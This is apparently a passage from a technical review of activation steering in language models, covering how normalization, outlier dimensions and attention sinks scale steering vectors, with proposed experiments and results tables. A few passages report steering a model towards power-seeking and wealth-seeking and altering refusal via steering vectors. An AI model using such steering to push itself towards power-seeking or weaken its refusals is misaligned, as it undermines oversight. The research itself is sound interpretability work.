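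To test how much individual neurons act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. They measured it once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held at the original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect. They found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B and several other models.

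This is the clearest evidence that an added vector can lower the gain in a real language model. It also suggests that the effect is negligible for most additions the size of a single neuron's output. Steering vectors can be much longer, so they may change the divisor more. Unlike entropy neurons, though, they also directly raise the logits of particular tokens.

### Two weak layers in Qwen

The most direct evidence on steering comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They steered models to solve mathematics problems better, using vectors trained by reinforcement learning instead of computed from contrasting texts. Each vector started at zero, and training rewarded correct final answers while the model's own weights stayed frozen. Each training step used 128 problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, with 16 attempts at each.

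The team trained a separate vector for each layer of two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and added it to the residual stream at that layer's output. They tested the steered models on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. In the main tests, the models sampled tokens directly from their predicted probabilities (temperature 1).

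Without steering, the Qwen model averaged 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% with greedy decoding. Training all the model's weights raised these scores to 43.8% and 46.0%. Vectors at every layer together reached 42.9% and 42.6%. With one vector at a time, the layers up to 22 scored between 35% and 40% with sampling, and then something went wrong:

| Mean score (%) by steered layer | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
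|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 35.5 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 38.2 | 36.9 | 29.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 37.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 38.7 |

The gap between layers 24 and 25 is 17 points with sampling but 7 with greedy decoding. More than half of it therefore depends on how the model distributes probability across tokens, and the rest depends on which token is most likely.

Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors after each component between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25 to locate the problem. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization closed most of the gap. They concluded that this normalization limits the effect of a vector added before it.

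The experiment does point to that step, but weakening is unlikely to be the full explanation. Normalization acts only on the copy of the stream that layer 25's attention reads, while the vector continues along the residual connection. If normalization had erased the vector from that copy, attention would have behaved as though nothing had been added, and the vector would still have reached layer 25's MLP and all later layers at full strength. A separate vector trained at layer 25's output scored 38.2%, so a vector can work well without passing through that layer's attention. It is more likely that the altered input made layer 25 add something harmful to the stream, or that training at layer 24 missed a vector that would have worked.

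Vectors added at earlier layers also pass through layer 25's normalization, and most of them work well, although the layers in between can change them first. In the last block of the same model, a vector trained after attention scored 38.8%, about the same as one trained before it. The Llama model has no comparable dip in its middle or late layers. The dip at layer 25 is therefore not a general consequence of RMSNorm.

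Sinii and colleagues also measured how vectors persist through later layers. For each input, they subtracted the unsteered stream from the steered one at every later layer and compared the direction of this shift with its average over the dataset. In Qwen, for a vector added at layer 0, the average cosine was 0.96 one layer later, 0.42 at layer 15 and 0.31 at layer 25, before rising to 0.57 at the last layer. The shifts became less alike between tokens but kept some common direction.

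They also compared each shift with the vector trained at the layer it had reached. For the vector from layer 0, the cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.31 at layer 1 to 0.02 at layer 25, so early vectors do not simply turn into the vectors trained at later layers. The cosine between layers 24 and 25 is 0.17, the lowest for any two neighbouring layers in the model. Training evidently found different solutions at these two layers.

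Cosines ignore length, so these measurements do not show how much of a vector survived. The vectors were also free to grow during training, and the study did not compare them at equal shares of the stream. Three things could each explain the dip: a vector so long that it diluted the context, weights in g that magnified the wrong coordinates, or a weak training signal. The training signal could be weak because RMSNorm also divides the gradients that pass back through it by r, though some of the gradient bypasses it along the residual connection.

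### Holding the divisor fixed

The test suggested earlier, holding the divisor at its unsteered value, could separate the effect of division from these other explanations. The experimenter runs the model without steering and records the divisor at every normalization layer and token position, then adds the vector and runs the model again with the recorded divisors instead of computing new ones. The weights in g still apply, and attention and the MLPs can still respond to the vector.

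Generated text complicates this because the recorded run no longer matches once the steered model picks a different token. The experimenter can feed both runs the same fixed text and compare next-token probabilities, or run the unsteered model on the steered text after each new token to get new divisors.

In the example with h of length 100, holding the divisor fixed at α = 300 gives v a size of 3 and the context a size of 1. The combined input is then more than three times its normal length, which never occurred in training, so nonsense text would be hard to interpret. A better test compares ordinary steering at α = 300 with fixed-divisor steering at α = 95. The size of v is 0.95 in both runs, but the context has a size of 0.32 in the first and 1 in the second. If the steered behaviour is equally strong in both runs and only the fixed-divisor run stays coherent, the loss of context caused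 the incoherence.

*Transforming Rank* shows that treating the scale as a constant removes the projection from the derivative and leaves only the division by r. Fixing the divisor therefore makes almost no difference for a small vector perpendicular to the stream. A further check is to fix the divisors at low α, which should not help weak steering unless v points partly along the stream.

No published study appears to have done this with steering vectors. The closest experiments remove something from the model instead of adding to it. Removal usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this a zero-sum dynamic and treats the normalization divisor as constant when estimating how much each component matters. This changes only the gradients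 used for the estimates, and the model itself still runs with ordinary normalization.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) fixed the LayerNorm divisors during the run itself. They removed three attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to work out which of two people a sentence should name next. Eight backup heads are known to take over much of this work, and the team tried to identify them by looking for heads that became more important after the removal. With every divisor held at its original value, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, and the method separated them from other heads more cleanly than when the divisors could change. Rescaling therefore accounted for only a small part of the compensation in this case.

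*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four unusually large coordinates to zero at the input of each full-attention layer in two models, either recalculating the normalization divisor or keeping the old one. Compared with recalculating it, keeping the old divisor raised the smaller model's mean benchmark score from 4.5% to 15.2% but lowered the larger model's from 28.9% to 22.3%. The effect of recalculating thus depended on the model, so it isn't safe to generalize about what normalization does after a disturbance.

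Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, came closer to testing additions. They built a simplified copy of a model, keeping the copy's attention patterns and divisors fixed, and applied the same disturbances to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, much more in the size of the effects than in their direction. The researchers suspect the fixed divisors are responsible, but they also replaced the copy's MLPs with approximations, whose errors would also accumulate across layers.

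Another approach is to compare models with and without normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) presents versions of GPT-2 that run without LayerNorm. Disabling three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium reduced the spread of its predictions by more than 3%. Disabling the same neurons in the versions without LayerNorm barely changed the loss. A next step would be to steer both kinds of model with the same vector, though the models differ in other ways. Their losses differed by about 2% even with the three neurons disabled and the spread of predictions matched.

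*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) varies the stream's length in steered models while keeping its direction fixed, but later layers still compute their own divisors. Most of the software for the full test already exists. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released the *circuit-tracer* library for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It supports steering and uses fixed LayerNorm factors when it traces how one feature affects another.

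## Outlier dimensions

RMSNorm divides the residual stream by the length of the whole vector, and in many language models one coordinate accounts for much of that length. Researchers call a coordinate an outlier dimension if it is far larger in magnitude than the rest for most tokens.

Suppose a stream of 4,096 coordinates has length 100. One coordinate is 95, and the other 4,095 together have length 31.2. A typical coordinate is then about 0.5, and the outlier is nearly 200 times as large. The outlier makes up 90% of the squared length, so it almost entirely determines the normalization divisor. Without it, the divisor would fall to 31% of its value, and every other coordinate would be 3.2 times as large after normalization.

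Adding 1 to the outlier lowers the gain on the other coordinates by nearly 1%, while adding 1 to an ordinary coordinate lowers it by about 0.01%. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same relationship for video generators. The factor that multiplies the other coordinates is 1 when the outlier is zero and falls steadily as the outlier grows.

### Outliers in current models

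Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four large open models and averaged the absolute value of each coordinate over all tokens and layers. All four had outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens. The model also has massive activations, which are extreme values on a few particular tokens: coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000 on the first token. DeepSeek-V3 also has both outlier dimensions and massive activations.

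The other two models have outlier dimensions without massive activations. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has learned parameters that replace attention sinks, the tokens that otherwise receive much of the attention. Qwen3-Next instead gates the output of its attention layers, as *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* describes. Qwen3-Next's largest activation is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 still exceeds all others across tokens.

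These coordinates contribute little to the layers' inputs because their learned RMSNorm weights are far below the average, for example 0.006 against about 1. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model that the team trained, the outlier was coordinate 304, and its weight fell as low as 0.004. With a weight of 0.006, the outlier of 95 in the example contributes only as much as an ordinary coordinate of about 0.57. It still shrinks the other coordinates, because RMSNorm computes the divisor before it applies the weights.

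Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the result. Let p be the outlier's size divided by the length of the stream, G the largest learned weight, and κ the outlier's weight divided by G. Then

root mean square of the output ≤ G √(1 − p² + κ²p²)

After the division, the squared coordinates average 1. The outlier holds a fraction p² of their total, which its small weight reduces to κ²p², and the other coordinates hold 1 − p². The output is at most 0.31G when p = 0.95 and κ = 0.006, and at most 0.87G when p = 0.5. A model can therefore reduce the input to a layer by enlarging one coordinate, but the bound does not show that any model does this in response to a disturbance.

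### Training without outliers

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need outliers by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each. The table gives the main results. "Gated attention" is the kind of gate used in Qwen3-Next.

| Version of the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 10 or at 100 | – | diverged |
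| Standard, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Tanh function in place of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, tanh function | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, tanh function followed by a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
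| Gated attention, gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

The tanh function acts on each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others. The outliers almost vanished, but the loss rose by 0.25. Some of that increase may come from the learning rate, because the tanh model trained stably only at about an eighth of the standard rate. Adding a gate after the tanh function, together with gated attention, reversed most of the increase.

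Clipping is a more direct test because it keeps normalization and only limits the outliers. Clipping at thresholds of 100 and below made the standard model diverge. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the damage in the standard model therefore came from disrupting attention, and outlier dimensions contributed little. The team reports one loss per version, so a difference of 0.003 could be chance.

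A less drastic change supported the same conclusion. Replacing the MLPs' activation function with one that produces smaller outputs cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002.

The last two rows of the table show other ways to provide the rescaling. In one version, a learned vector multiplies the stream before RMSNorm, so a coordinate can have an ordinary size in the stream and still dominate the divisor. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one entry of this vector reached 7.19, while the RMSNorm weight on the same coordinate was 0.06. Multiplying by that entry would make a steering vector's component in that coordinate count about 50 times as much in the squared length.

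Gated normalization adds a gate after RMSNorm:

y′ = σ(W₂ · swish(W₁y)) ⊙ y

Here y is the RMSNorm output, W₁ compresses it to a small number of values (e.g. 16), and W₂ expands these into one value per coordinate. Swish is a smooth activation function, and the sigmoid σ keeps every gate between 0 and 1. In the larger model, this gate also removed the persistent outlier, and the RMSNorm weight furthest from 1 was 0.73. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 54.8, although one mathematics benchmark accounted for nearly 40% of the gain. One shared gate for all coordinates reduced outliers about as much but hardly improved performance. Its effect on outliers fits the idea that they exist to rescale, since a shared gate can only rescale the whole vector.

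*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in a design that uses a second softmax to mix the outputs of earlier layers. The largest activation in a small Llama model rose from below 5 to as much as 28. Letting both softmax steps assign weight to nothing, together with a related change to the mixing, cut the largest activation by 82% on average across three models.

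Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training, but a finished model may need it less. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) starts with ordinary normalization and gradually replaces it with fixed factors that do not depend on the input. On a dataset of simple stories, replacing the internal normalization layers this way raised the loss only modestly. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm described earlier support the same conclusion. In such models, neither an outlier nor a steering vector can change the gain of the replaced layers.

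Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps. One possible reason is its effect on training, since RMSNorm passes back weaker gradients when the stream's norm is large. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues that massive activations may arise to weaken gradients in this way. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise argues that a large norm does little harm when the model computes its output but matters when gradients flow back. Both papers concern massive activations, but any large coordinate would weaken gradients in the same way.

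### Steering past a constant outlier

In the example, adding a steering vector of length 31.2 raises the stream's length from 100 to 104.7 if the vector has no component in the outlier coordinate and is at right angles to the rest of the stream. Normalization then shrinks the context by about 5%. Without the outlier, the same vector would raise the length from 31.2 to 44.1, and normalization would shrink the context by 29%.

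| Context left after normalization, relative to no steering | α = 10 | α = 31.2 | α = 100 | α = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an outlier of 95 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Without an outlier | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The vector's share of the squared length is

α² / (95² + 31.2² + α²)

The 95² term acts like the constant σ in the neural equation. If the outlier stays the same across texts, it matches σ more closely than the length of the whole stream does.

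*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves a precise version for the heads of certain linear-attention models, which also normalize their output. If the vector to be normalized is a large part b in a fixed direction plus a perpendicular part c that carries the content, then

RMSNorm(b + c) ≈ √d (b/‖b‖ + c/‖b‖)

where d is the number of coordinates. The error is at most ρ²/2 of the output's length, where ρ = ‖c‖/‖b‖. The algebra is the same for an outlier dimension. In the example, ρ is 0.33 before steering and 0.46 after it, so the error is at most 5% and 11%. Within that margin, the layer receives the context and the steering vector simply added together and divided by 95.

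A constant outlier makes the effect of steering level off at a higher strength than it otherwise would. The outlier shrinks the steering vector, but it shrinks the context by the same factor, and the layer's weights were trained on inputs of that size.

An outlier can also make a steering vector look small when it is large relative to the rest of the stream. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B with a vector about 17% as long as the stream, which it describes as comparable to earlier work. In the example, a vector of length 17 would lengthen the stream by only 1.4%, but it would be 54% as long as the context outside the outlier, which is nearly all the layer reads. Llama may not have an outlier of that relative size at the steered layers. An operator can check by computing the stream's length without the outlier coordinates.

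### Steering vectors that change the outlier

The result is different if the vector has a component in the outlier coordinate. A component of −50 cuts the outlier from 95 to 45 and the length of the stream from 100 to 55. Normalization then amplifies everything else by about 1.8 times, including features of the prompt unrelated to the target behaviour. That would take a large vector, since at the 17% strength even a vector lying entirely in the outlier coordinate could amplify the rest by only 19%.

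An outlier that is the same in the positive and negative sets cancels out of a difference of means. A small difference between the sets can still matter because the outlier is so large. Suppose it averages 95 in the positive set and 93 in the negative set, and the difference vector has length 5. The outlier coordinate of that vector is 2, which accounts for 16% of the squared length. Scaled to length 31.2, the vector changes the outlier by 12.5. Adding it shrinks the context by 13%, and subtracting it enlarges the context by 8%.

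No published study appears to report how much of a steering vector lies in outlier dimensions, but one paper's measurements limit how large that share could be. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) ranked the coordinates of difference-of-means vectors by size in four models. The largest 51% to 54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared length. They interpret this as sparsity, but a vector of independent, normally distributed values would need about 55% of its coordinates to reach 95%. If one coordinate held 16% of the squared length, as in the example above, the vector would still need about 53%. The measurements therefore rule out vectors that consist mostly of outliers, but an outlier could still hold enough of the squared length to change the gain.

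*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) kept only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of a steering vector for Llama 3.2 3B, and the vector's effect on one benchmark fell by about 5%. The selection favoured coordinates where a small change had the largest effect on the model's predictions. An outlier coordinate with a tiny RMSNorm weight has almost no direct effect, so it could be selected mainly because it changes the gain. Comparing the nine coordinates with the model's outliers would show whether any were selected this way.

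Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) deliberately steered large coordinates in *Embracing Anisotropy*. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they computed a steering vector by subtracting Gemma 2 2B's average activations on questions it got wrong from its average on questions it got right. They then added either the whole vector or only its components in the coordinates with the largest average values. The whole vector raised accuracy by 1.51 points on average, and the restricted one raised it by 3.09. The restricted vector did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5.

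The advantage is small. Each subject had 50 test questions, so one more correct answer adds 2 points. Roh and colleagues report each method's best score over all settings, and the restricted method had the number of coordinates as an extra setting to vary. They did not measure the divisor, so the restricted vector might have worked by adding information or by changing the gain.

The same problem affects their experiments on removing coordinates. Setting the most important coordinate to zero at every layer lowered Qwen3 8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%, about the level of guessing. In Gemma, most of the coordinates that mattered this much were among the largest. Removing an outlier deletes whatever it encodes, but it also amplifies everything else, by 3.2 times in the example. In the earlier experiment, removing four large coordinates while keeping the old divisor helped one model and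 harmed another, so neither the deletion nor the amplification explains every case.

### Whether outliers respond to steering

So far, the outlier has changed only when the steering vector had a component in that dimension. Outliers would actively counteract steering only if later layers enlarged them in response to the vector. No published study appears to have measured the size of outlier dimensions in a language model with and without steering.

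A model could learn such a response, since Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons that lengthen the stream mainly to change the divisor. There is also some evidence against it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks create the large values in massive activations. Later contributions to the same coordinates are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller, until the last few blocks cancel the outliers. If outlier dimensions on ordinary tokens develop in the same way, a vector added in the middle layers arrives after the outlier has formed, and the layers that follow hardly change the outlier.

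Outliers may vary with the text, although Qiu and colleagues infer from their stability across inputs that they do not carry information about particular inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, Roh and colleagues found that coordinate 334 had an average value in one biology question of 2,048 on the marker that opens the text, 324 on the first word, and between 130 and 147 on words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular". Across a set of biology questions, 84 of the 100 tokens with the highest values were biological terms. Steering towards biology might therefore enlarge this coordinate simply because the model represents more biology.

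To test whether the outlier responds to steering, an experimenter would run the same text with and without the vector at several strengths and record the outlier at every later layer. Subtracting the vector's own component leaves the part that other layers added. The experimenter would also run random vectors of the same length, to check whether any disturbance has this effect, and unsteered text on the target topic, to measure how large the outlier normally is there. The experimenter could then reset the outlier to its unsteered value during a steered run. If the missing effect returned, the outlier's growth was the cause. Resetting the outlier is a more specific test than fixing the whole divisor, because the steering vector can still lengthen the stream.

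The outlier would have to grow a lot to offset an increase in α. In the example, doubling α from 31.2 to 62.4 with a constant outlier raises the vector's size after normalization from 0.30 to 0.53. To keep it at 0.30, the outlier would have to grow from 95 to about 198. The context would then shrink to 48% of its unsteered size, and the vector would still be twice as long as the context. Because a growing outlier lowers the gain on everything, it is a poor explanation for cases where steering has little effect and the text remains fluent.

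### Steering with gated normalization

Gated normalization could act on the steering vector more selectively than division by a shared number, which scales every coordinate equally. Qiu and colleagues found that coordinates with large values after RMSNorm tend to get smaller gates. A steering vector concentrated in a few coordinates would make those coordinates large, and the gates might then shrink them while leaving most of the context unchanged. The gates are always positive, so they cannot reverse the sign of any coordinate.

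The gates' response would also depend on the vector's direction. The gates depend on the stream only through the few numbers that W₁ produces, so even a long vector would leave them almost unchanged if it hardly changed those numbers. To test whether the gates weaken steering, an experimenter could record them with and without steering, then repeat the steered run with the gates fixed at their unsteered values. A larger steering effect in the repeated run would show that the gates had been weakening it.

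No published study appears to have steered a model trained with gated normalization. A fair comparison with an ordinary model would have to account for the missing outlier. Setting α to 17% of the stream's length gives a vector of length 17 in the example with the outlier, but only 5.3 in a stream with the same context and no outlier. The gated model would then seem to resist steering even if its gates had no effect on the vector. Scaling α to the length of the context alone would avoid this error.

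## Attention sinks

Attention also divides by a shared total, like RMSNorm, but its total runs over tokens instead of coordinates. Each layer's attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every token position, a head computes three vectors from the normalized stream: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j up to and including itself, which gives a score:

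sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √dₕ

Here dₕ is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ valueⱼ

The attention softmax has the form of the normalization equation for V1, with exp(sⱼ) as the driving input and no constant σ. The weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot turn off its output by giving every token zero weight, even when no earlier token is relevant.

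An attention sink avoids this because it is a token with a high score and a small value vector, so it adds a lot to the softmax denominator and little to the output. Similarly, in V1, a grating perpendicular to a neuron's preferred orientation suppresses the neuron without driving it.

Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and a value of zero, and ten content tokens each have a score of 1. The content tokens contribute 10 × exp(1) ≈ 27 to a total of about 176, so they get 15.5% of the attention. The table shows what happens if steering changes only the sink's score.

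| Sink's score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention left for content | 57.5% | 33.2% | 15.5% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Size of the head's output, relative to a score of 5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Raising the sink's score by 2 reduces the output to about a sixth, and lowering it by 2 nearly quadruples the output. Adding 2 to every score would change nothing, because the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor. A change in the sink's score can lower or raise a head's output, whereas RMSNorm always lowers the gain when a perpendicular vector lengthens the stream.

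Luo, Dai and colleagues prove that an attention head can need a sink to produce a small output. Suppose the sink's value has length at most c₀, and every other value has a component of at least c₁ in some shared direction. For the output's length to stay below δ, the sink's weight must be at least (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁). With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the sink must receive at least about 73% of the head's attention. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. In most layers, heads that gave the first token over 70% of their attention added much less to the residual stream than heads that gave it under 30%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

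### How the first token becomes a sink

The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the start of the text. The first token can only attend to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each attention layer multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix. Sun and colleagues found that this moves almost any first token towards one direction in the early layers. An early MLP is extremely sensitive to that direction. A few coordinates of its output grow with the square of the input's component along that direction, which creates the massive activations. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so later in the text.

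Like outlier dimensions, these few coordinates cause RMSNorm to shrink the rest of the vector. Here the effect is so strong that the normalized vector is almost the same whatever the first token is, so that token's key is almost constant across prompts. Attention sinks form in the heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of content tokens.

Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared their sink ratios, a measure of how common sinks are. Adding an extra RMSNorm to the output of each attention and MLP block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing RMSNorm with a tanh function cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. Shrinking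 the keys had a larger effect on the sink ratio, which fell to 4.1% when each key had 8 dimensions instead of 128, probably because keys with so few dimensions leave too little room to separate the sink from the content.

Both the start marker and the first position can produce a sink. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the token at position 16, a sink appeared at the marker's new position, but the new first token also became one. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), removing the marker largely eliminates the sink in Mistral, while in other models the sink recovers after the first two layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that if a model always had the marker in training, removing it eliminates the sink and greatly reduces performance. Omitting the marker when computing or applying a steering vector may therefore change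 the gain of the model's heads.

A learned number b can replace the sink token:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

GPT-OSS, one of the models that Qiu and colleagues examined, uses a learned term of this kind. Luo, Dai and colleagues use a version with b fixed at 0, so the constant is 1. This is the closest match in attention to divisive normalization in the brain, because the constant corresponds to σ. With b = 0, ten content tokens that each score 1 together get 96% of the attention, and ten that each score −3 get 33%. The head can therefore produce a small output by giving every token a low score. Gated attention can also make the output small, by multiplying it directly.

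Steering cannot change b, but it can still change the scores of the content tokens. Ordinary softmax cancels a shift that is equal for all tokens, but with a learned b the same shift would change the size of the output. In the first example, replacing the sink with a learned term of b = 5 and adding 2 to every content score would raise the content's share from 15.5% to 57.5%. A model with learned sinks may therefore respond to some steering vectors that would leave an ordinary model's attention unchanged.

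### Steering the queries

The effect of steering on attention is easiest to calculate when the operator adds the vector to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, analysed this method, called query-space steering. (This is a different Luo.) Each query becomes q + αv, where v now has as many coordinates as a query, and the score of token j rises by

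α v · kⱼ / √dₕ

Only differences between scores affect the weights, so what matters is the change in the gap between two tokens i and j:

α v · (kⱼ − kᵢ) / √dₕ

The keys and values in that head stay the same. RMSNorm cannot shrink v, because the head computes its queries after normalization. If token j is the sink and the gap increases by 2, the content's share in the example falls from 15.5% to 2.4%. Reversing the sign of α instead raises it to 57.5%.

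Luo and colleagues measured how such shifts affect the tokens that matter in ordinary tasks. For each head, they defined the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention without steering. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set usually contained fewer than 30. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking at a strength of 4 and measured the change for each head at each generated token. The focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of these cases and at least 25 points in 10%. The losses became more frequent as the strength rose.

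Some of the resulting mistakes look like a failure to read the prompt. One mathematics problem included the $15 cost of a pizza delivery, but the steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the price was missing. At a steering strength of 5, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 such problems, compared with none without steering.

Query-space steering acts only by changing attention weights, so preventing all such changes would also eliminate its effect. This would happen if v were orthogonal to every difference between keys. Luo and colleagues also tried an approximate version, which removed only the directions in which keys vary most and could have left a useful part of v intact. Removing directions that held just 20% of the variance eliminated most of the steering effect.

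The paper's method, SKOP, is more selective. It runs the model on 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks and finds the directions that separate the keys of focus tokens from those of all other tokens. It then removes these directions from v, but only in the 20% of heads where v would disturb the focus tokens most. Attention can still shift within each group of tokens.

| Score on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No steering | Query-space steering | SKOP |
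|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility (1 to 4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness (%) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (%) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (%) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (%) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (%) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The first four rows are the steering targets, and the last four measure side effects. Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduces damage by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. Averaged over the four side-effect benchmarks, the damage falls from 33 points to 4 on Llama (a factor of 8) and from 32 to 7 on Gemma 9B (a factor of less than 5).

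SKOP limits the damage from steering by changing the vector's direction as well as its length. Only shortening v in the same heads, to the length it has after the projection, gave almost the same truthfulness score as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1), but accuracy on common sense and mathematics averaged 36.4% instead of 62.6%. When Luo and colleagues steered only those heads, the part of v that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the damage.

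In one experiment, steering also weakened as the prompt got longer. A vector meant to make Llama put its whole reply in quotation marks worked 88.5% of the time with 1,000-token prompts but 36.4% of the time with 16,000-token prompts. With SKOP, the rate fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%. Shifts in attention therefore seem to cause part of this loss, though Luo and colleagues tested only one model and one formatting task.

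A focus token is any token that receives a lot of attention, whatever its value vector contains, so a sink can be one. In the example at the start of this section, the sink has 84.5% of the attention and would be the only focus token. Steering that took attention away from the sink would then count as a loss of focus, even though the head would be passing on more of the content. The pizza example suggests that real content does lose attention, but the measurements do not show how much of the lost attention had been going to sinks.

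*Inherited Heads* (2026) measured the sink separately in language models that take audio input. It directly raised the attention scores of one speaker's segment. Of the attention this segment gained, 41% came from the sink, 42% from the text of the prompt and 17% from the other five segments. The intervention weakened the sink, so these heads probably passed on more information than before, whereas gain control would suppress an added signal.

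### Steering the residual stream

A steering vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys and values at once. *What Drives Representation Steering?* separated these effects for vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. For each new token, the researchers ran the model without steering, stored all its attention weights, and used them in the steered run. This reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.8% across Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Reusing the unsteered value vectors instead reduced it by 64%.

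The experiment also tests whether sinks counteract steering, because fixing the attention weights keeps each sink's share of attention at its normal level. If the vector had weakened its own effect by strengthening the sinks, fixing the weights would have made steering more effective. Instead, fixing them made steering 3% to 15% less effective across all six comparisons. This is good evidence that sinks were not holding back these vectors. However, the researchers had chosen vectors and layers that worked well, which left little room for improvement. Repeating the experiment with a vector that fails, or with behaviours other than refusal, would be more informative.

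Attention weights can matter much more in other models. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on questions that require following links in a graph. Transferring only the attention weights from a steered run to an unsteered one raised one model's accuracy from 39% to 62%, while full steering reached nearly 100%. In another model, Ouro, the same transfer produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 with full steering and none without steering. Steering in these models determines which computation each loop performs, so it is not surprising that it acts mainly through the attention weights.

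Sinks can also limit how much of v passes through the values. Sinii and colleagues point out that when v is added just before the last layer, its contribution through the values does not depend on the attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so if every value contains the same amount of v, any weighted average of them does too. This requires normalization to shrink v equally at every token. Where the first token has massive activations, normalization shrinks v much more at that token than at others, so attention to it passes on less of v.

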